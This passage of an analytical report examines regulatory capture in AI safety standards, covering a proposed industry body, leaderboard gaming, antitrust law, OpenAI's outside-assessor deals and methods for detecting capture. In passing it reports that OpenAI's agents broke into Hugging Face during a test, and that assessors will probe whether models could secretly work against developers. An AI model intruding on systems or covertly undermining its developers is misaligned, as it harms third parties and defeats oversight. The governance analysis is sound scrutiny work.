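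Certifying auditors raises a similar problem, because very few people can do the work. Beth Barnes, a reported candidate for scientific adviser, founded METR, a non-profit that tests AI models and is one of the outside assessors OpenAI has hired. Another reported candidate, Paul Christiano, sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and advises the government's AI testing centre. Both are respected researchers, and excluding everyone with such ties might leave nobody qualified. But if Barnes took the job, SAFA would need a rule to keep her out of any decision about METR's certificate.

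### Practising for the test

Benchmarks can also favour the companies that get the most practice on them. The best evidence comes from Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks AI models. Users ask two unnamed models a question and vote for the better answer. The site is a privately run benchmark, not a standards body, but companies advertise their rankings on it.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Shivalika Singh and colleagues, 2025) analysed about two million of these contests and found that a few companies could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the result they liked. Meta tested 27 private versions in the run-up to the release of Llama 4. If all 27 were equally good, and luck typically moved each measured score by ten points (one standard deviation), the best score would be about 20 points too high on average.

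Developers also had unequal access to the users' questions. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received around a fifth of all the data from the contests, while 83 models with openly available weights had received less than a third combined. To test whether this mattered, they trained a model on different mixtures of data. Raising the share of Arena data from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate on a related test from 23.5% to 49.9%. Its score on a test of general knowledge did not improve, which suggests that the model had learned what Arena users like.

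The operator disputed the study, saying that it contained factual errors, that any developer could submit models for private testing, and that the ranking showed the models companies actually released. The last point is only a partial answer, because fresh votes on the released model would remove the effect of luck but not the advantage of having seen more of the users' questions. The operator accepted a recommendation to change how it chose which models to show, and later released more of its data. It also became a venture-funded company and began selling evaluations to model developers.

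Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, a Canadian AI company whose models appeared in the ranking, so they had an interest in the result. They partly inferred who received how much data, but the training experiment doesn't depend on anyone's motives.

Unequal practice on benchmarks would matter more at SAFA, where benchmark results might determine which companies face review. Hassabis anticipates the problem. Under his plan, SAFA would at first develop its tests in consultation with the frontier labs, and later write its own and keep them secret. Until then, the founding labs might know the tests better than a newcomer.

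### The case for a private body

The shortage of expertise is the strongest argument for SAFA. The US government has a testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), but some members of SAFA's working group doubt that it has the resources to test increasingly complex models. CAISI has also been unstable. Kahn reports that its director resigned in July 2026 after about three months, and that the administration had replaced its first choice for the post because he had once worked for Anthropic. If the government will not hire people from AI companies, it will struggle to find anyone who has trained a frontier model.

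Speed is another advantage. Hassabis wants a body that revises its tests about every three months, whereas CEN and CENELEC had to cut a stage from their procedure to finish their first AI standards by the end of 2026. The realistic alternative may be no rule at all, since Congress had passed no significant AI law by July. According to 李, the White House told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before it would get more involved.

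Some scholars favour private regulators even where legislation is possible. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose that governments set the outcomes they want and license private regulators to achieve them. Each AI company would have to hire a licensed regulator of its choice. The regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods, and a government could revoke the licence of any regulator whose clients caused too much harm. Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes voluntary certification by an authorised private body, which would protect developers from some lawsuits over what their customers did with a model.

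Competition gives companies a reason to choose a lenient regulator, as Lerner and Tirole's model of forum shopping would predict. Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to prevent this by measuring results. That could work for common harms, such as fraud, but it works badly for rare disasters. If a lax regulator's clients together run a 5% risk of a catastrophe each year, the regulator still has a 60% chance of a spotless record after ten years, and by then it may have taken most of its stricter competitors' clients. The government would also have to inspect the regulators' methods, which would require some of the expertise it lacks.

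Under both proposals, a public authority would license or authorise the private regulators, but none would do so for SAFA as reported.

### The objections

In September, Aidan Gomez, Cohere's chief executive, accused the leading American AI companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepted that AI needs guardrails and said the dispute was over "who writes them, who gets to participate and whose interests the rules are protecting".

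Gomez competes with the three founders, so Yackee's research on self-serving accusations is a reason to check his claim against other evidence. Cohere has not opposed common standards in general. In November it signed the "Paris call for AI safety and security", a voluntary declaration whose signatories promise to develop and follow common technical standards. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic also signed, but Google and Meta did not. Cohere's signing fits Gomez's statement that he objects to who writes the rules. It could also reflect a preference for promises that impose little burden, since critics quoted in Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* point out that nobody can enforce the declaration.

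Meta's Mark Zuckerberg rejects industry-wide coordination on safety and thinks each company should take responsibility for its own products. Each company would then set its own standards, which would prevent a cartel but also allow any company to set low ones.

SAFA has no regulator above it, which is a more serious weakness because it does not depend on anyone's motives. Hassabis himself proposed federal oversight in the original plan, but the founders have reportedly gone ahead without it. Even FINRA, with a federal commission above it, was slow to reform the deletion of complaints. If SAFA adopted a weak test, no public authority could order it to write a better one. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio told Kahn that he understood the practical case for starting with voluntary rules but wanted "a clear and precise roadmap" to mandatory ones, along with independent audits.

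The critics have identified conditions that would make capture easy, but none of this shows that SAFA has been captured. It has not published a standard that anyone could compare with the public interest, and no internal document has surfaced that shows its founders trying to exclude a rival or weaken a test.

### What antitrust law already allows

Hassabis suggested that the body might coordinate "a slowdown in development among the Frontier Labs" if the danger became serious enough. Such an agreement could be both valuable for safety and profitable. Suppose three companies each spend $2 billion a month on training new models, and each is afraid to stop alone. If they all pause for three months, they save a combined $18 billion and can sell their existing models for longer. They may also use the time to fix a dangerous fault. An outsider who saw only the agreement could not tell whether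 safety or profit mattered more to them.

American antitrust law permits much of what SAFA is reported to plan. Competitors may write safety tests together, agree on a form for reporting incidents and warn each other about weaknesses in their systems. Courts usually weigh the benefits of such standards against their harms, and registered standards bodies face lower damages. Companies can also ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a plan, and any company may slow its own work without seeking approval.

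An agreement among competitors to delay releases or limit training is much riskier legally. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected a similar safety defence in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society had forbidden its members to compete on price, arguing that cheap engineering would lead to unsafe buildings. The court replied that a trade body may not decide for itself that competition is dangerous, and that such an argument belongs before Congress. AI companies that agreed to a pause could argue that their case is different, but the risk would still be considerable.

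A waiver would remove that risk, but it could also remove the remedy that Hydrolevel and Carlon used against the boiler and conduit standards. If SAFA refused to certify a competitor's model for a bad reason, a broad waiver might leave the competitor with no one to sue. The chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, one of the two federal agencies that enforce antitrust law, has voiced suspicion of companies that want both regulation and an antitrust exemption. Regulation can keep newcomers out, and an exemption would let the established companies coordinate while protected from new competition. The suspicion is reasonable, though a company that sincerely feared an accident might also ask for both.

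Courts have usually required public supervision in return for antitrust immunity. In 2015 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against a North Carolina board, run mostly by practising dentists, that had told non-dentists to stop offering teeth whitening. The board was a state agency, but it could not claim the state's immunity because no disinterested official actively supervised it. SAFA would have a weaker claim because it would not be a government agency.

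Congress could write a narrow antitrust exemption that covers only pauses in AI training, expires after a fixed period and requires an official to approve each agreement. The Defense Production Act of 1950 already gives companies a similar defence against antitrust suits when they carry out a voluntary, government-sponsored agreement for national defence. The Attorney General must first find that no arrangement less harmful to competition would serve the purpose. Whether a pause in AI training would qualify is uncertain, but the Act shows that companies could coordinate without a general waiver of antitrust law.

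### "Employee-like access"

The companies have meanwhile made promises about outside assessors that people can compare with what followed. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators "permanent, employee-level access". Sam Altman then pledged "employee-like access" at OpenAI. OpenAI was under pressure at the time because, during a test in July, its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and code.

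OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks:

- Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which the model learns from rewards.
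- Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own tests of whether its models behave as intended.
- Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training.

The assessors have more access than outside evaluators have usually had. They can see some unreleased models, source code and training data. Apollo will have a team of six inside the company for four months. OpenAI may not remove a finding from Apollo's reports just because it is unfavourable.

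But Apollo's access is much narrower than an employee's. It covers agreed claims, particular models and set periods, and OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may talk to, although Apollo can suggest names. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI may withhold information that is technically hard to provide or that would create a security risk or expose its intellectual property. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*).

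Suppose an engineer who is not on the approved list tells Apollo that a monitoring system was switched off for two days during training. Apollo must bring OpenAI into the conversation before discussing the substance of the claim. It may publish the claim only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, perhaps from the system's logs. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. These rules prevent Apollo from publishing a rumour as fact, but they also give an engineer who fears for their job good reason to say nothing.

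OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded assessment and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the list, and that they can use a set process to get statements from the company about what they learn informally. That is a fair defence of a first trial, but Altman's promise did not include these limits. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher whom OpenAI had recently dismissed, called it "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". He may have a grievance, but the published terms are narrower than the promise.

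In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the AI commentator thezvi welcomes the programme because nobody forced OpenAI to create it, but thinks it falls short of Altman's pledge. Both judgments seem right. The gap shows why it matters who writes the standard for assessors. If SAFA defined "embedded assessment" by what its founders already do, the November terms could become the norm, and a company could comply fully while offering less than Altman promised.

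### Deadlines under the White House accord

OpenAI presented the assessments as part of its commitments under a different arrangement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page accord on 29 September, along with OpenAI's president. According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, it calls for four layers of control at each company: internal monitoring of its models, an internal team to check the monitoring, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to oversee the rest. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court.

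The accord has wider support among large companies than SAFA does, since Meta and Nvidia, whose chief executives had publicly opposed new AI rules, signed it. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop industry standards, so they could end up doing some of SAFA's work in a different forum. Microsoft's chief executive attended the event but did not sign.

CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists the dates that administration officials set when they met the companies on 3 December. By the end of December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for internal controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards in place, and it "will aim" to have its board committee meet to review compliance.

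These dates make the accord easier to check than a general promise of safety. But each company could meet all of them with an auditor it chose and paid, the arrangement that produced false reports in Gujarat. The companies also write their own minimum standards, and the announced milestones do not set how strict those must be. OpenAI may already have met the deadline for an auditor, depending on whether four assessors with separate, limited tasks count as one. The auditors are to report to the board committees, and the announced terms do not require anyone to publish the reports. In February, outsiders may therefore learn that a committee met but not what its auditor found.

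## What evidence would show capture in AI safety standards

Most research on capture in AI concerns legislatures and government agencies rather than standards bodies. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, held 17 interviews about American policy with congressional staff, academics and people from think tanks and advocacy groups. They approached nobody who was then working for a developer of general-purpose models. The interviewer showed the experts a list of ways in which companies can influence policy and asked which mattered most. They named these six most often:

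| Channel | Interviews (of 17) | What companies do |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Steer debate towards some problems and solutions and away from others |
| Advocacy | 13 | Lobby officials in meetings, at dinners and through trade associations |
| Academic capture | 10 | Fund researchers or supply the computing power they need |
| Information management | 9 | Choose what officials learn about the models |
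| Status | 7 | Benefit from officials' deference to their expertise and prestige |
| Media capture | 7 | Sponsor articles and host events with news outlets |

These counts measure what experts worried about, not how often any channel changed a rule, and a prepared list may have prompted some of the answers. Most of the experts did not think that companies had captured American AI policy, and Wei and colleagues warn against claiming that they had. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) searched 100 news articles instead and counted 249 cases of 27 patterns of capture. That count depends on what journalists chose to report, and it doesn't show whether the influence changed any clause either.

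Metcalf argues in *AI safety and regulatory capture* (2025) that AI safety has "enormous potential" for capture. According to Dickinson's *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), Metcalf's reasons are rapid innovation, unequal information and concentrated resources. These are good reasons to expect more capture in AI than in a field such as plug design, but they don't show whether any particular standard has been captured. An investigator would have to gather evidence of that clause by clause.

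### Write the baseline down first

Before drafting ends, an investigator should define what the standard would need to require to serve the public interest. Someone who sets this baseline after reading the finished standard can always find something missing.

Suppose a committee's first draft of a standard for testing AI models says, "An outside evaluator shall test each model for at least 200 hours before release." The published version says, "The developer shall have a team of at least fifty employees test each model for an appropriate time before release."

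Early in the drafting, the investigator could ask several groups separately for the weakest rule they would accept, and publish the dated answers. Security researchers might ask for at least 150 hours of outside testing, academics for 80 and small developers for 40. A cut from 200 hours to 100 would not then be evidence of capture, because 100 falls within the range of those answers. But if all three groups required an outside evaluator, a published clause without one would fall short of every group's minimum. Groups could revise their answers in response to new evidence if they gave a dated reason.

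This method can detect only large shifts, because people disagree about what AI rules are for. The experts Wei and colleagues interviewed named 14 goals. Preventing harm came up in 15 interviews, and no other goal came up in more than seven.

Finding independent groups is also hard. One AI ethics researcher described asking a group of critics of corporate influence at a conference how many had ever been affiliated with DeepMind, and a large percentage had. The investigator can't exclude everyone with such ties but can publish the ties and check whether people without such ties give similar answers.

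The baseline should not just adopt the industry's own measures of safety. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) argues that companies can use evaluations and alignment techniques, which are meant to make models behave as intended, to redirect regulators' attention. A committee that counts hours of testing may never check whether the tests work. The investigator could instead plant ten known dangerous behaviours in a trial model and require testers to find at least eight. This would give people who disagree about how safe a model must be a common measure, though it would not settle their disagreement.

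### Follow each clause

The next step is to keep a log with one row for each requirement in each draft. Each row records who must act, what they must do, whether the verb is "shall" or "should", any numbers or exceptions, and the date. If the committee deletes a requirement, its row stays with a note of the deletion.

In the example, the log might record that the third draft removed the 200 hours, the fourth removed the outside evaluator, and the fifth added the team of fifty. Each change needs its own row because different people may have proposed them for different reasons. Perhaps the 200 hours were removed because nobody could define an hour of automated testing, while a large developer asked for the other two changes.

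Many of the experts worried about agenda-setting, so the log has to begin before the first draft. Otherwise it would miss any duty that the committee never wrote down. One think-tank executive told Wei and colleagues that the stage before a legislative proposal exists may matter most, because it determines what the draft law looks like. For a standard, the investigator would compare the law or the official request with the project's scope and list any duties that have no corresponding clause.

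### Link the changes to people

For each important change, the investigator then looks for who proposed it, who employed that person, and any earlier comments or meetings on the subject. The order of events can rule out some explanations. If the editor removed the outside evaluator in March and the developer first asked for this publicly in May, the May request did not cause the change, although the developer may have asked earlier in private.

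Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) tried part of this on a large scale in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*. They collected 13,698 comments that US agencies had received on 40 proposed regulations and requests for information about AI, and kept 2,664 after removing short comments, duplicates and mass campaigns. They then used a language model to extract the sources that each comment cited. Checked against hand-labelled documents, about four-fifths of the citations it extracted were correct, and it found 81% to 90% of those present. It identified only about 65% of commenters' organisations, but the researchers needed it for this only where official records had gaps.

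In comments of equal length, universities and civil society groups cited more than twice as many sources as businesses did. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses. Commenters of every type often cited their own organisation's work, but 38 of the 779 commenters made 55% of these self-citations. Those 38 included universities, companies, trade associations and civil society groups. When businesses cited their own research, 75 of the 117 citations were to papers that had not been peer reviewed, compared with 178 of 462 for universities.

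Tran and colleagues conclude that their data give little support to the idea that public comments alone are a means of information capture, in which companies gain control by supplying more technical material than anyone else. That conclusion is stronger than their method allows, because information capture can work through volume, and comparing comments of equal length removes much of the difference in volume. They also left out reports attached to comments, and a company's unpublished test results may not appear as a citation. This method could have missed the letters from chemical companies that shaped limits for workplace air.

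The study still shows that a small team can trace who supplied which evidence across thousands of documents. It could not show who changed a rule, since many of the 40 proceedings had not yet produced one. Alexander Love's 2026 study of 854 federal rules, which Tran and colleagues describe, found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to public comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often mentioned comments from well-resourced groups only to reject them, which Love thinks they do to build a record that will survive a legal challenge. An investigator should therefore count a comment as successful only if the requirement itself changed, even if the committee praised the comment in its reply.

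### Compare similar requests

Comparing success rates can mislead if companies and other groups ask for different things. Suppose companies submit 150 comments that correct the wording and 50 that ask to change a duty, while civil society groups submit 10 and 40. If the committee accepts 80% of corrections and 20% of requests to change a duty, whoever makes them, companies succeed with 130 of 200 comments (65%) and civil society groups with 16 of 50 (32%), a gap due entirely to the kinds of comments each submitted.

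Now suppose that the committee accepts 20 of the companies' 50 requests to change a duty but only 4 of the civil society groups' 40. This gap needs another explanation. The companies may have more power over the committee, or they may have given it better evidence. Blind scoring of the proposals, as described in the section on statistics, would help distinguish between these explanations.

The most informative comparison is between identical requests from different developers. If the committee refused to drop a requirement for outside evaluators when a small developer asked, but agreed when a large one asked a month later, the request's merit is a less likely explanation for the change. The investigator would still have to check whether new evidence had arrived in between. They should also report the important clauses individually, because an overall success rate would understate the influence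 of a company that lost thirty arguments about definitions but won the one about outside evaluators.

### Find the plan and work out who pays

To show capture in Carpenter and Moss's sense, an investigator also needs evidence that the industry acted and that it intended the result. One example would be a company's own trial in which outside evaluators found eight of ten planted behaviours and its employees found five, followed by an email in which the company plans to tell the committee that employees do just as well.

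Wei and colleagues report that many companies that support AI regulation in public are much less supportive in private. Such a difference is worth recording, but it may be ordinary bargaining. When a famous executive has influence because people defer to them, there may be no plan to find. Wei and colleagues define capture as a result against the public interest that industry influence led to, and they don't mention intent. Carpenter and Moss's definition requires intent, so the same record could meet the first definition but not the second, and the investigator should say which one applies.

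The last check is whether the rule requires anything new of the companies that wrote it. Suppose the three largest developers already employ more than fifty testers each. The published clause requiring fifty testers would cost them nothing and let them avoid outside evaluators. A developer with thirty employees would have to hire fifty more people, which at $300,000 each would cost $15 million a year. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want regulation to codify what they already do, so that only their competitors have to spend more.

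Many of the records that these steps need are now closed:

| Step | Records needed | Open | Closed or missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | The law or official request, and dated outside views | The AI Act and the Commission's request | Dated baselines, which somebody would have to collect |
| Clause log | Every draft | Drafts of the EU code of practice | JTC 21's working drafts |
| Links to people | Comments, minutes, and the names and employers of those who proposed changes | Most comments to US agencies | JTC 21's minutes and its experts' employers; minutes of the code's developer workshops |
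| Comparison | Accepted and rejected requests, with reasons | Some agencies' published replies | JTC 21's internal comments and decisions |
| Action and intent | Plans, emails and payments | What lawsuits, leaks and information requests have released | Most company files |
| Who pays | The final text, and companies' practices and costs | The final EU code and companies' published safety policies | Most cost figures |

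SAFA has apparently not yet published anything that would fill a row of this table. A standards body could publish the evidence for the second, third and fourth rows without revealing companies' trade secrets. It would have to release its drafts, the employers of its experts, and a log of each request with the committee's answer, but it could leave out the discussion. Some experts would probably move their bargaining to private calls, but their requests would still have to enter the log before the text could change.

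### Too lax, too costly or both

Nobody knows how much testing makes a powerful AI model safe enough to release. Investigators of the tar method or the workplace air limits could check the numbers against studies of smokers or workers. But some of the disasters AI standards are meant to prevent have never happened, so there may be no injuries to count, and qualified people disagree about whether a given rule is too weak or too strict.

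People who worry about capture also disagree about which direction it would take. Dickinson expects large technology companies to shape laws about new technology to protect themselves from competitors, and prefers to rely on general law, such as liability for harm. Most of the experts in Wei and colleagues' study feared weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors. One of them, an economist, thought such barriers hardly mattered when training a model could cost a billion dollars. Another said that AI companies were not yet seeking protection because they had not succeeded in selling their products, but that reason is now out of date. Dean Ball, in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, says that technology companies have rarely lobbied for barriers against competitors in recent decades. He adds that many other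 groups, such as lawyers and media companies, might try to sway an AI regulator because AI threatens their income.

An investigator who accepts all of these theories at once can treat any rule as evidence of capture, a strict one because it burdens small rivals and a lax one because it spares large firms. To avoid this, the investigator should predict before the final draft which clauses a company will support and which it will oppose. For the testing standard, the investigator might predict that large developers will oppose outside evaluators and support fixed staffing requirements. If they then support both, the prediction was wrong and the case for capture is weaker.

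The published testing clause is both lax and costly. Suppose 200 hours of outside testing costs $500,000 and finds eight of the ten planted behaviours, while the team the clause requires costs a newcomer $15 million a year and finds five. A newcomer that releases one model a year would then pay thirty times as much for less protection. Investigators should look for such clauses first, because people can agree that they are bad even if they disagree about how much safety is worth. A bad clause may still be an honest mistake, so investigators would also need the other steps.

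### How much each finding is worth

Some findings should change an investigator's estimate of the chance of capture much more than others. Suppose, hypothetically, that 200 of 1,000 standards bodies are captured. Before looking at any evidence, an investigator would give each body a 20% chance of being captured.

Suppose 200 of 1,000 standards bodies are captured, and industry has a majority in 95% of the captured bodies and 85% of the others. Then 190 captured bodies and 680 uncaptured ones have an industry majority, so the chance that a body with such a majority is captured is 190 out of 870, or about 22%. This is barely higher than the 20% rate among all bodies, because industry majorities are nearly as common in uncaptured bodies. For the same reason, counting the industry members of JTC 21 could not settle whether companies had captured it.

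If 200 of 1,000 bodies are captured, and investigators find a document connecting a weakened clause to a company's plan in 30% of the captured bodies and 2% of the others, then 60 captured bodies and 16 uncaptured ones have such a document. Finding one therefore raises the chance of capture from 20% to 60 out of 76, or about 79%. Adding evidence of an industry majority would raise it to only about 81%, if the two findings are otherwise unrelated.

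The result depends heavily on the assumption that such documents turn up in only 2% of uncaptured bodies. They could be more common, because executives exaggerate and a committee may weaken a clause for good reasons that happen to suit a company's plan. If the figure were 10%, finding such a document would raise the probability of capture to only 43%. The result also depends on the initial estimate of how many bodies are captured. If that estimate were only 5%, the probability would end up at 44%, even with the original 2%. If AI is unusually prone to capture, as Metcalf argues, the investigator should start from a higher estimate, but still needs evidence about the particular body.

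Searching many clauses creates false alarms. If each clause in a standard free of capture had an independent 2% chance of matching some company's plan by accident, a search of fifty clauses would have a 64% chance of finding at least one match. Investigators should therefore choose the most important clauses in advance, or report how many clauses they searched.

Failing to find such a document is evidence against capture only if the search could have found one. With the original numbers, a full search that finds nothing lowers the probability of capture from 20% to about 15%. If the body refuses to open its records, the search would probably find nothing whether or not the body was captured, so the probability should stay close to 20%. The refusal might raise suspicion, but not by much if bodies that haven't been captured also keep their records closed.

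### What would count against capture

An investigator should list in advance the findings that would weaken the case:

- Outsiders repeat the company's tests and confirm the reason it gave for changing the clause.
- The largest companies lose on the clauses that would cost them most. JTC 21's refusal to adopt the international standard's definition of risk is one example.
- On similar requests with similar evidence, small companies and civil society groups succeed about as often as large ones.
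- Groups with opposing interests ask for the same rule. Platformer's *The case for a little AI regulation* made a similar point at the time of the British AI safety summit in 2023, when challengers as well as the largest companies were asking governments to intervene.
- The final rule makes the companies that wrote it change an expensive practice of their own.
- The committee tightens the clause when evidence of danger appears, and the companies do not obstruct it.

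None of these findings alone would show that a body had not been captured. A company may lose a dispute over a definition because it has already won the one over scope, and a small developer may support a large one that it hopes to sell to. But if most of the findings held for the important clauses and the records were open, an investigator should be willing to say that the companies had influenced the standard without capturing it.

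### Should capture be presumed?

A rival view is that the investigator should presume capture whenever a body consistently adopts the industry's proposals, unless the body proves otherwise. One good reason for this is that the body and its members hold the records, so they can disprove a false accusation much more easily than an outsider can prove a true one. Another is that requiring a document that shows intent rewards companies that write nothing down.

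Uncaptured bodies also adopt many industry proposals, because companies employ most of the experts and can drop weak proposals before submitting them. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 bodies are captured, and that 70% of captured bodies and 40% of uncaptured ones adopt at least four-fifths of the industry's proposals. Then 140 captured and 320 uncaptured bodies would reach that threshold, so presuming that any body that reaches it is captured would be wrong about seven times in ten.

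Companies could also easily avoid the presumption. A group of companies that won all of its 40 proposals could submit 40 more that it expected to lose, and its success rate would fall to 50%. The presumption would mainly affect companies that had not thought of this tactic.

False accusations of capture can also do harm. Wei and colleagues cite a study of Boston's ride-for-hire industry, which found that accusations of capture helped make deregulation seem legitimate. An AI company could similarly try to get rid of a sound safety standard it disliked by calling it captured.

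These objections apply mainly to treating the presumption as a verdict. They are much weaker if a high adoption rate only obliges the body to open its records, because an honest body then loses some time and privacy but keeps its standard. A public authority that planned to rely on the testing standard could ask for the drafts, the names of the experts' employers and the reasons for each important change before recognising it. If the body refused without a good reason, the authority could decline to rely on the standard without deciding whether anyone had captured the body. SAFA, as reported, would have no authority above it, so its customers and insurers would have to make the same demand.
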